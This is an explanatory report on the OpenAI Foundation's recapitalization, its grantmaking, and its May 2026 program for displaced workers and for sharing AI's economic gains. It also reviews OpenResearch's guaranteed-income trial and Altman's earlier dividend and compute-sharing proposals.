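# OpenAI Foundation programs for displaced workers and for sharing the gains from AI

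## The OpenAI Foundation and its money, up to March 2026

In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, committed an initial $250 million to Economic Futures in the Age of AI, a program on the economic effects of AI. This report covers two of the program's three strands: help for workers and communities that may soon lose jobs to AI, and new ways of sharing the income AI produces. By December 2026 there were few public signs of progress. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a new workforce nonprofit. But on October 1 its home page listed three priority programs, none of them on jobs, and the ten newest items on its news page that autumn included no launch under either strand.

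Two organizations share the OpenAI name. The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation") is a charity that makes grants. OpenAI Group PBC ("the company") builds and sells ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose charter names a public purpose alongside earning money for shareholders. The Foundation, not the company, promised the $250 million.

### How a charity came to own a quarter of an AI company

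OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business and moved its activity there. As a result, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited by Thalia Beaty (2026) in the Associated Press report *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*.

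By 2024 the nonprofit was a very small charity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, the form US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service, lists one employee, $4,433 in contributions, $7.6 million in grants and total assets of $14.7 million, down from $22.7 million a year earlier. Those assets plainly do not include the nonprofit's claim on the company's future profits at anything near its market value. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned in Beaty's report that such forms capture OpenAI's activities poorly. The 2024 return supports his point, since much of its list of charitable accomplishments consists of the company's own products and research, including the video model Sora.

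That claim on future profits was potentially enormous. Under the old structure, investors in the business could earn only up to a cap, and any profits beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. This was in effect a contractual rule for sharing an AI windfall, but it would pay out only if the company someday earned extraordinary sums.

The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and he soon returned. These events set off an effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so those of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated,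 and California, where it has its headquarters, had leverage. A revised plan kept the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 both attorneys general said they would not oppose it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had completed what it calls a recapitalization. Ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation replaced the old profit rights, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025) valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $500 billion. According to the technology site Neowin, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

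The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It can receive them if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. If the number of shares stayed the same, that would mean a company worth more than $5 trillion around 2040. In the statement, OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" but gave no number.

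Mowshowitz thinks 26% was not a fair exchange. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the argument that the nonprofit was selling its claim on the most lucrative futures, and that a sale at fair market value would have left it with more than half of the company. OpenAI replies that the warrant positions the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Outsiders cannot settle the question because they do not know the size of the warrant. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the deal by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticized it, calls the restructuring a major loss for the public but grants one advantage, that shares let the nonprofit begin spending sooner.

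Taylor announced a pledge alongside the shares, writing that the Foundation would "initially focus on a $25B commitment" in two areas. The first is health and curing diseases, starting with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The second is "AI resilience", meaning practical technical defenses against the risks of AI, modeled on the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. Beaty noted that the pledge had no deadline. It also did not include jobs, so anything the Foundation has since promised to displaced workers is outside its largest commitment.

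### What "controls" means

The Foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. This power does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so the Foundation would keep it even if new investors reduced its percentage.

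Not For Private Gain states that the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells or merges material assets, or creates new stock that carries votes on directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an AI model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, so at least this part of the Foundation's control is more than a formality.

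None of this lets the Foundation spend the company's money, so it depends on its own assets for grants. The mission-only rule covers safety and security, and does not require the company to share revenue, prevent layoffs at its customers or pay for anyone's retraining. The company must provide the Foundation with staff and other resources free of charge, under a support agreement that neither has made public.

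Largely the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sits on both while running the company. After the recapitalization, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, and the agreements with the two states required at least one more such director within a year. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each also runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. In September, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, would join its board and attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement, though most Foundation directors still sit on both boards.

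The overlap between the two boards is awkward for a program on jobs and on sharing AI's gains. A serious study of taxes on AI profits, for example, could lead to recommendations that would cost the company money, and most of the directors overseeing the study would also be directors of the company. The states' agreements provide for annual training on directors' separate duties to each board, which is a weak safeguard if those duties conflict. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The approval rights and the committee's two delays suggest that this is too harsh a description of safety oversight, but there is less evidence about grantmaking.

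### Why $130 billion is not $130 billion to spend

Much of the Foundation's wealth exists on paper, according to the Chronicle. The company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a valuation such as $500 billion is the price per share that investors paid in the latest private deal, multiplied by the total number of shares, most of which nobody has tried to sell. The Foundation probably could not sell a large part of its holding quickly at that price.

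The Foundation is unlikely to receive dividends from OpenAI for now. Leaked accounts for 2025, summarized by Fortune (2026), show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. To raise cash, the Foundation would have to sell shares privately or borrow against them until a stock market listing makes sales easier. Altman said in October 2025 that a listing was "the most likely path" for the company, given how much capital it would need.

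The paper value of the Foundation's stake has kept rising. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the holdings on December 31, 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. It also reports that the Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. The article cites no document for the holdings or the grants, so both figures should count as secondhand until the Foundation's 2025 tax return confirms them, though the grant figure closely matches a round the Foundation announced that December. By June 2026, Fortune reported the company's latest valuation as $852 billion. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September, somewhat less than 26% of $852 billion, perhaps because new share issues had reduced the Foundation's percentage.

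It is harder to tell how much the Foundation could pay out. Its reported grants for 2025 were nearly three times the nonprofit's total assets at the end of 2024, so it must have received new money in between. In announcing the recapitalization, Taylor referred to "a direct path to major resources" but did not explain how or when shares would become cash.

The law does not require the Foundation to spend at a minimum rate either. US private foundations, the legal form of many charities funded by an endowment, must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a UCLA law school paper, explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from that minimum. On the Foundation's $167 billion stake, 5% would be more than $8 billion a year, but its board can choose to spend far less and has done so.

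### The first grants and the $1 billion plan

The Foundation's first large round of giving came from the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million fund for community organizations. The idea developed from the work of a temporary advisory commission that OpenAI convened in 2025, whose members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. The commission recommended that OpenAI give its nonprofit much greater resources and consult communities widely about how AI affects them.

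On December 3, 2025, the Foundation awarded $40.5 million from the fund to 208 US nonprofits. Their work includes technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The grants averaged just under $195,000. About 3,000 organizations applied, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* entry, which would mean that roughly one in fourteen received a grant. The $40.5 million was OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then and equaled about 0.03% of the $130 billion stake.

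Some of this money went to work-related projects, but the round was not a program for displaced workers. Technology training for young people mainly serves those about to enter the labor market. Someone who loses a claims-processing job at 50 has different problems, such as a mortgage to pay and skills that employers no longer want.

The OpenAI Foundation first listed jobs as a separate funding area on March 24, 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor wrote that the Foundation expected "to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year across four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. The sum included early spending toward the $25 billion pledge. The Foundation would distribute the money through external grants and programs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion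 in 2026* (2026). Taylor did not say how much would go to each area. The $1 billion was for all four, though the headline on Beaty's report, as Fortune published it, gives the impression that the whole sum was for jobs that AI will destroy.

The four areas were also at different stages. Life sciences had three chosen topics, including Alzheimer's disease, and a head, Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. AI resilience also had three topics and a head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Taylor gave jobs and economic impact one paragraph, writing that the Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners, economists and policymakers, and intended to put "substantial resources" behind the most promising approaches. Taylor did not name a head or a budget for this work.

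Not For Private Gain objects that the foundation is moving too slowly. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and $1 billion is less than 1% of the value of its stake. The group finds this odd in an organization whose leaders expect AGI soon, since the early years would then matter most. A reasonable reply is that going from $41 million to $1 billion in a year is already a 24-fold increase, and a charity with a handful of staff could easily waste $8 billion. That reply is weaker for jobs than for medicine, because much of the help displaced workers need, such as cash and job search support, doesn't depend on a scientific discovery. In March the jobs area had no plan or budget, though Taylor promised more detail "in the coming weeks".

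## Earlier cash experiments and proposals from OpenAI and Sam Altman, 2016 to spring 2026

The Foundation had no plan for its jobs area in March 2026, but OpenAI had long been involved with the subject. In January 2016 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, announced that the firm would fund a study of basic income, or regular cash payments with no conditions. The project became one of the largest randomized trials of cash payments in the United States, and OpenAI's nonprofit helped pay for it. Altman later proposed a national dividend, and then a share of computing power for everyone. In April 2026, a month before the Foundation's commitment, OpenAI published its own list of policy ideas.

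### Who paid for the OpenResearch cash study

OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Altman backs, organized the study. Altman gave $14 million, Twitter founder Jack Dorsey gave $15 million, and Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, gave $6.5 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food*.

The contribution from OpenAI's nonprofit has to be pieced together from several records. Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, a database profile of the nonprofit's giving, lists $10.1 million to UBI Charitable, an organization in Oakland, California, which is 49% of all the grants in the profile. OpenAI reported $10.25 million in grants on its 2020 tax return, up from $150,000 the year before, so UBI Charitable probably received nearly all of the 2020 money. On its 2024 return, OpenAI listed "a comprehensive basic income study" among the projects it had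 sponsored. None of these records show the money going from UBI Charitable to the study's participants, but the amount and timing are consistent with that.

*Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, a newsletter article from the University of Toronto Department of Economics, credits OpenAI with a larger sum, $24 million of almost $40 million in payments. That figure probably includes Altman's personal $14 million as well as the nonprofit's $10 million. The $10 million alone was by far the nonprofit's largest known grant before the Foundation's first big round in December 2025.

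### How the study worked and what it found

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Their household incomes in 2019 were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $29,900. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. The $1,000 payments raised recipients' household incomes by about 40%.

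The organizers tried to keep recipients from losing other benefits because of the cash. The payments counted as gifts, so recipients owed no tax on them, and legislators passed measures to protect their means-tested benefits, according to the Administration for Children and Families, a US federal agency. The study excluded households that received federal disability benefits or lived in publicly subsidized housing.

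Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, and the gap grew over the three years. For each dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents, leaving the household roughly 71 cents better off. Vivalt and colleagues reported a 3.9 percentage point drop in the share of people in the labor market in the September 2025 version of their paper, and a 4.1 point drop in the newest abstract.

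These effects are differences from the control group. Without that group, the cash would have seemed to raise employment rather than lower it, because enrollment took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment was high. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, 58% of recipients had jobs at the start and 72% at the end. Employment in the control group rose from 59% to 74% over the same period as the economy recovered.

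*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 US cash pilots between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, cash raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave cash to 500 people or more, and small trials produce noisy results. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review by an advocacy group, concludes that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 pilots and mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight.

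The size of the payment may also influence its effect on employment. Vivalt and colleagues point to two randomized programs with smaller payments: $400 a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, and $333 a month for new mothers in four cities. Researchers found no significant effect on employment in either program.

The OpenResearch team also looked for benefits that might make up for the lost work, and found few. The cash did not lead recipients to better jobs, though one hope for such payments is that they let people turn down bad jobs and wait for better ones. Spells without a job averaged 7.8 months in the control group, and the cash added 0.8 months. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but they applied for fewer jobs. The researchers asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, and their estimates rule out a wage gain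 of more than 60 cents an hour.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not spend measurably more time on childcare, looking for work or improving their skills. They showed more interest in starting businesses but were no more likely to start one. The payments had no significant effect on education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more.

Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services and saved little. The Decoder's summary mentions food, rent and help for other people. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), found large improvements in stress and food security that did not last. Recipients used hospitals and emergency departments more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. They also rated their well-being higher in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

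These findings don't make the program a failure, since poor households had more to spend for three years and most kept working. University of Chicago Urban Labs, a partner in the study, cautions that the early findings leave out any benefits to children and other household members. But the results will disappoint anyone who hoped $1,000 a month would lead to better jobs or lasting health gains.

### What the study can and cannot show about displaced workers

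The researchers chose participants for their low incomes, whether or not they had lost a job. More than half were working when they enrolled, and some of the rest may not have worked for years. A displaced worker has just lost a regular salary, often along with health insurance and the value of skills built up in one occupation. An extra $12,000 a year would raise a household income of $29,900 by about 40%, but it would replace about 17% of the pay from a lost $70,000 job.

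No participant was over 40 when the study began, so it provides little evidence about workers in their fifties, who may have fewer years to recover the cost of retraining.

The effect of the three-year limit on the results is harder to judge. People who know that payments will stop have a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent dividend might reduce work more. But standard theory predicts that people will save much of a temporary payment to spend over many years, and these participants spent nearly all of theirs as it came. If they paid little attention to the end date, they might have behaved much the same with permanent payments.

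The study also could not test what happens when jobs become scarce, because its 1,000 recipients got their payments while employment was recovering. If AI removed jobs across a whole region, payments to everyone there would also support local shops and landlords, and people who worked less would leave openings for others. A trial that pays only a few people in each place cannot measure either effect.

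The job search results are probably the most useful for a program on displacement. They suggest that cash and extra time alone do not lead people to better jobs, at least among low-income adults under 40. Vivalt and colleagues note that the added time out of work was small compared with the effect of extending unemployment insurance. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to give displaced workers cash, but it does not replace a trial among people who have just lost their jobs.

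### The American Equity Fund

In March 2021, before the results were available, Altman proposed something much larger in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything". The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Altman expected AI to lower the price of most goods and services in a similar way, since labor is a large part of their cost. For example, if robots can build a house from materials found on the site, the cost of building falls toward the cost of renting the robots.

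Cheaper goods are little help to people with no income, and Altman expected AI to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He therefore proposed an American Equity Fund that would give every adult citizen an annual payment in cash and shares. Companies worth more than a set amount would pay the fund a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in their own shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Owners of private land would pay the fund 2.5% of the land's value each year in dollars.

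The tax in shares is the unusual part, because a company would pay it by issuing new shares instead of using cash. Even a company with large losses, such as OpenAI, could pay. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, since their percentage of the company would shrink. After ten years, the new shares would make up about 22% of the company. Altman argued that companies can hide profits or move them abroad, while a public that owns shares gains whenever the company does. The concentration of share ownership helps explain the appeal. Gardels writes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities.

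Altman estimated that the dividend would be roughly $13,500 a year per adult, close to the $12,000 a year that OpenResearch was paying its participants. He valued US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in a decade, to a total of $160 trillion. He then subtracted 15%, because a new tax makes the taxed assets less attractive to own, which left $136 trillion. Taking 2.5% of that gives $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

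Much of the dividend depends on the doubling. At the 2021 values, with the same 15% reduction, each adult would have received about $6,800. The 2.5% tax applies to the whole value of an asset every year, so if a company's shares return 7% a year, the tax takes more than a third of the return. Altman accepted that the rate would have to stay well below companies' average growth, and suggested constitutional limits on it.

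The land tax has its own legal problem, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. States with low land values per person would need rates much higher than 2.5% to raise their share. A national land tax like Altman's would therefore probably need a constitutional amendment, or some way for the states to collect it.

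### Computing power instead of money

On the technology podcast *All-In* in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of basic income. Each person would receive a share of the computing capacity that runs an advanced AI model, which they could use, sell, or donate to something like cancer research. He returned to the idea in July 2025 on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. In this version, everyone would receive an equal share of part of the world's AI output, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and produce.

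The attraction is that people would own part of what produces the wealth. If AI does more of the economy's work, the right to run it could become more valuable, and recipients would share that gain directly, without the government first taxing profits.

One weakness of the plan is that most people without a business or research project of their own would sell their share, because they need dollars for expenses such as rent. They would then be receiving cash, but the amount would depend on the market price of computing. That price could easily fall, since chips and models keep becoming more efficient and everyone who needed money would be selling at once. The government could promise a minimum price, but then it would need tax revenue again. The plan would also make households dependent on the companies that run the models. OpenAI is one of those companies and would gain from a policy that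 turned its product into a kind of public benefit.

Altman offered the idea in conversation and never worked out who would supply or pay for the computing. It was much less developed than the American Equity Fund, which had a tax rate and a calculation.

### OpenAI's proposals of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's accompanying newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, divides the paper's proposals into eleven on the economy and nine on safety and oversight. The company called the proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman told Axios that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

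The best-known proposal was a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. It would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, somewhat as Alaska pays residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The proposal resembles the American Equity Fund without the tax. To finance it, the paper proposes only that policymakers and AI companies work together "to determine how best to seed the Fund". It gives no starting amount, which is the most important number because the fund's income depends on it. Altman later suggested giving such a fund 5% of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post on a Financial Times report. That would be a single contribution, much less than the 2.5% a year planned for the American Equity Fund.

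In the United States, taxes on wages pay for much of Social Security. If AI moves income from wages to profits, those taxes will bring in less just as more people need help. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists options that include higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and taxes related to automated labor. It also lists tax credits for employers that keep and retrain workers. OpenAI gave no rates and did not commit to supporting a particular tax.

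Under the safety-net proposal, the government would first make sure that existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, can handle a large rise in claims. It would then set thresholds for disruption caused by AI. When disruption crossed a threshold, extra cash, training and wage insurance would start automatically, and they would phase out once conditions improved. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

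Automatic rules could get help to workers faster, because Congress often takes months to agree on emergency aid. But choosing what to measure is difficult, because unemployment figures do not record whether AI caused a job loss. A threshold based on the overall unemployment rate would trigger payments in any ordinary recession, and could miss a city where thousands of office workers had found new jobs at half their old pay. The idea therefore depends on better data about AI's effects, which is the subject of the third strand of the Foundation's program.

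Several other proposals concern work. Under "efficiency dividends," employers, rather than the government, would pass savings from AI on to workers as better benefits or shorter hours, for example through trials of a 32-hour week. Workers would have a formal say in how their employers use AI. Portable benefits would let people keep health coverage and retirement savings when they change jobs. This matters especially to displaced workers, since many Americans lose their health insurance when they lose their jobs. OpenAI also proposed more jobs in care and education, and a benefit for people who look after family members.

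The list does not include Altman's idea of giving people a share of computing power. The closest proposal is a "Right to AI", which means affordable access and training. People could use AI but would own nothing they could sell, and they would not necessarily get the best models. In a passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI wrote that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models".

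### How critics responded, and what followed

Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's motives. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* describes the paper as marketing presented as policy. Its best example is the section on entrepreneurs, which asks policymakers to help workers start companies using AI but gives state and federal government no defined role. Nicastro (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the ideas old and failed but agreed with OpenAI on portable benefits, because tying health insurance and pensions to an employer makes it harder to change jobs. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, was more favorable in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), crediting OpenAI for "putting this on paper" and agreeing that the US safety net is falling behind.

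Both the praise and the suspicion seem fair. Few companies publish proposals for taxing their own industry, and the paper warns that the gains could end up with a few firms "like OpenAI". But the paper doesn't say how large the fund would be or what the tax rates would be, so the company risks little by endorsing them.

OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 shows the same difference in commitment. On AI safety, OpenAI (2026) supports specific state measures, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. On the economy, it names no bill but promises to work with policymakers on an agenda that "contemplates" portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets. Its section on data centers and energy asks governments to keep tax rules "predictable".

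The company also offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to support further work on the April ideas. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and stopped taking new ones, and it was reviewing possible grant recipients. These grants are separate from the Foundation's $250 million.

Several of the April ideas reappeared in the Foundation's program in May. Its work on displacement covers unemployment insurance, wage-loss insurance, retraining and workers' say over AI, and its work on sharing AI's gains includes public wealth funds. The program does not include Altman's 2.5% tax or $13,500 dividend. A charity can pay for a trial of wage-loss insurance in one city or state, but only Congress could create a national fund and the taxes to pay for it.

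## The May 2026 commitment and the response to it

The OpenAI Foundation published a plan for its jobs area on May 27, 2026, nine weeks after Taylor had promised more detail. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Divya Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba committed "an initial $250M" of the Foundation's money to work on the economic effects of AI. The post covers many ideas but gives very little detail on how the Foundation will divide or spend the money.

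### Three areas and no budget for any of them

The program's first area, "understanding the shift", covers independent measurement and forecasting of AI's economic effects. "Supporting the transition" covers helping workers and communities through near-term disruption. "Building economic security" covers new ways to organize economies that AI has transformed and share the gains. The program is for people around the world, whereas OpenAI's April proposals mostly concerned American policy. The post singles out low- and middle-income countries as a concern.

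Outside organizations can receive money through grants, open calls for proposals and institutional partnerships. The Foundation also planned to build a team to do some of the work itself, and to help start new projects. Soni and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that this sets it apart from a typical nonprofit funder, which only passes money on. They added that organizations other than nonprofits could also receive grants.

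Siddarth and Zaremba invited the public to describe what they were seeing in their work, communities and economic lives. They hoped these accounts would reveal what formal research misses, and called the invitation an early step toward broader channels for public input. The invitation did not give people a vote on how to spend the money. People who had lost jobs could not apply for help because the program funds organizations.

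The Foundation expected to announce its first initiatives "later this year", the only timeframe given in the post. The post does not divide the $250 million among the three areas, set a deadline for spending it or give eligibility rules for applicants. It also sets no numerical targets, such as a number of workers to help or trials to finish. The word "initial" suggests that more money may follow, but the post gives no amount.

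For displaced workers, the most important omission is how the Foundation will divide the money. It could spend most of the money on forecasting and only a little on workers without breaking any promise in the post. An equal split would give worker support about $83 million.

### What the post lists for workers

For people who lose their jobs, Siddarth and Zaremba list support during the job search, easier access to unemployment insurance and expanded wage-loss insurance. They also list pathways into growing sectors and help applying past experience to new roles. An insurance clerk who has spent 20 years finding errors in claims, for example, may not know which other employers would pay for that skill.

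In the post, Siddarth and Zaremba write that retraining "may be part of the answer" but has "mixed evidence" behind it. This is unusually frank, since governments and companies often offer retraining first. They want evaluators to ask whether people end up with better work, more stability, broader capabilities and more real choices. This is a better standard than the number of people who complete a course, though "real choices" will be hard to measure and the post doesn't define how much improvement would count as success.

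Two other items go beyond helping individuals find work. One would give workers "agency over AI deployment", which means influence over how their employers use AI, and give citizens a voice in the institutions that shape economic change. Workers with this influence could change an employer's decision to cut a job, whereas unemployment benefits arrive after the cut. Siddarth and Zaremba don't specify how workers would get this influence, whether through unions, contracts or seats on company committees.

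The other is governments' ability to deliver help. A law can entitle people to benefits that an old computer system takes months to pay. Improving these systems may be one of the best uses of a charity's money, because a grant for better claims software has a limited cost, while the state keeps paying the benefits.

Siddarth and Zaremba also want AI tools to offer career, legal, financial and healthcare guidance to people whom existing services don't reach well. They say these tools must be accessible and that their future users should help design them. This could benefit OpenAI as well as the public, since the post doesn't rule out grants for tools that run on OpenAI's models. They promise pilots "at a meaningful scale" across several approaches but set no minimum size.

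### Why the program also covers sharing the gains

Most of the help for workers assumes that they can find another job and that wages will remain people's main source of income. Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledge that these measures "are not designed for" a world where automation accelerates, gains become highly concentrated or the share of income paid as wages changes a lot.

If a country's income doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion while the workers' share fell from 60% to 30%, workers as a group would still earn $60 billion, and the owners of companies, land and other assets would receive all the growth. This could happen without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut, so neither unemployment insurance nor wage-loss insurance would pay out anything extra. In a harsher case, employers would need far fewer people at any wage, and retraining would not lead to a job.

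For such a future, Siddarth and Zaremba argue, people will probably need "durable stakes in the systems creating value". Their options for raising the money are:

- taxing labor less, and capital and economic rents more (economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset or business in use);
- windfall mechanisms, which divert part of unusually large profits to the public;
- public wealth funds, with Norway's Government Pension Fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund as models.

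People could then receive their share as income, capital, public goods, essential services, or jobs and public works programs. The post also lists new forms of data governance, without explaining them, and access to compute. Including compute brings back Altman's idea of giving everyone some computing power, which OpenAI had left out of its April paper.

Tax rates, contributions to a fund and dividends could adjust automatically to signs such as a falling labor share, displacement or extraordinary returns. OpenAI had proposed automatic triggers for safety-net spending in April, and the May post extends the idea to taxes. Accurate measurement would then be even more important, because companies would have a reason to dispute any statistic that raised their tax bill.

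The Foundation did not endorse any of these options. It offered to help turn them into "testable designs" by working out how to finance each one, which institution would run it, what risks it might create and what evidence would show whether it works. But a charity can test only part of such a policy. For example, it could pay a dividend to one town's residents for several years and learn how they spend it, but it could not levy a national tax on AI profits to see whether companies move abroad.

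Siddarth and Zaremba are particularly interested in using simulations to study how whole economies change. In these computer models, AI simulates many households and firms that respond to one another, and researchers change a rule to see what happens. Simulations can cheaply expose an obvious flaw in a design, but they are weaker evidence than a trial because their results depend heavily on how realistically the simulated people behave.

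### Who leads the program

The post lists two names, Zaremba and Siddarth, but does not say who heads the program. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the Foundation's AI resilience work, ranks higher in the Foundation's published structure. Siddarth's background is closer to the subject. The Journal of Democracy's short author profile *Divya Siddarth* lists past work as a political economist at Microsoft, research posts at Oxford, Stanford and Harvard, and the directorship of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. That experience may explain the post's emphasis on public input.

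Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), published four weeks after the announcement, lists the heads of life sciences, AI resilience and AI for civil society, but nobody specifically in charge of the economic program. The Foundation also had no executive director and had been trying to fill the position since March.

The program's place within the organization is also unclear. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, published a few days after the May announcement, set out four initial priorities: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Jobs were not on the list. Zaremba explained in the second footnote that AI's economic effects belong to the broader resilience agenda, but that the Foundation was developing a separate program for them because of the scale of the economic transition.

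A later job advertisement from the OpenAI Foundation, *Head of Econ Lab*, seems to put the work back under AI resilience. It lists "the future of the economy" among the resilience team's subjects, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity. It also refers to "four programs" at the Foundation but names only three, none of them on jobs.

Whether a jobs program falls within AI resilience could affect how much money is available for it. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment covers AI resilience and life sciences, so a program within AI resilience might draw on it, while a separate jobs program would depend on whatever other funding the board approves.

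The advertised job pays $300,000 to $600,000 a year to lead a small team studying the economics of "transformative AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. The team's projects could include simulated economies and new economic theories. The head would choose projects, fund them through grants, fellowships or commissioned research, and end those that weren't working. One suggested hire is an expert on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy.

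These are reasonable things to study if AI may change the economy as much as the Foundation expects, but the job has little to do with helping recently laid-off workers. It fits the measurement and gain-sharing areas much better than worker support, which the May post also promised to fund.

### What $250 million can pay for

The commitment equals about 0.2% of the $130 billion stake that the Foundation received in October 2025. By the end of that year, the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, which lowers the proportion to 0.15%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that took the $167 billion figure from the Foundation's tax filing.

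$250 million divided equally among the roughly 170 million people in the US labor force would give each person a one-time payment of about $1.50. Altman's American Equity Fund was supposed to pay every adult about $13,500 a year.

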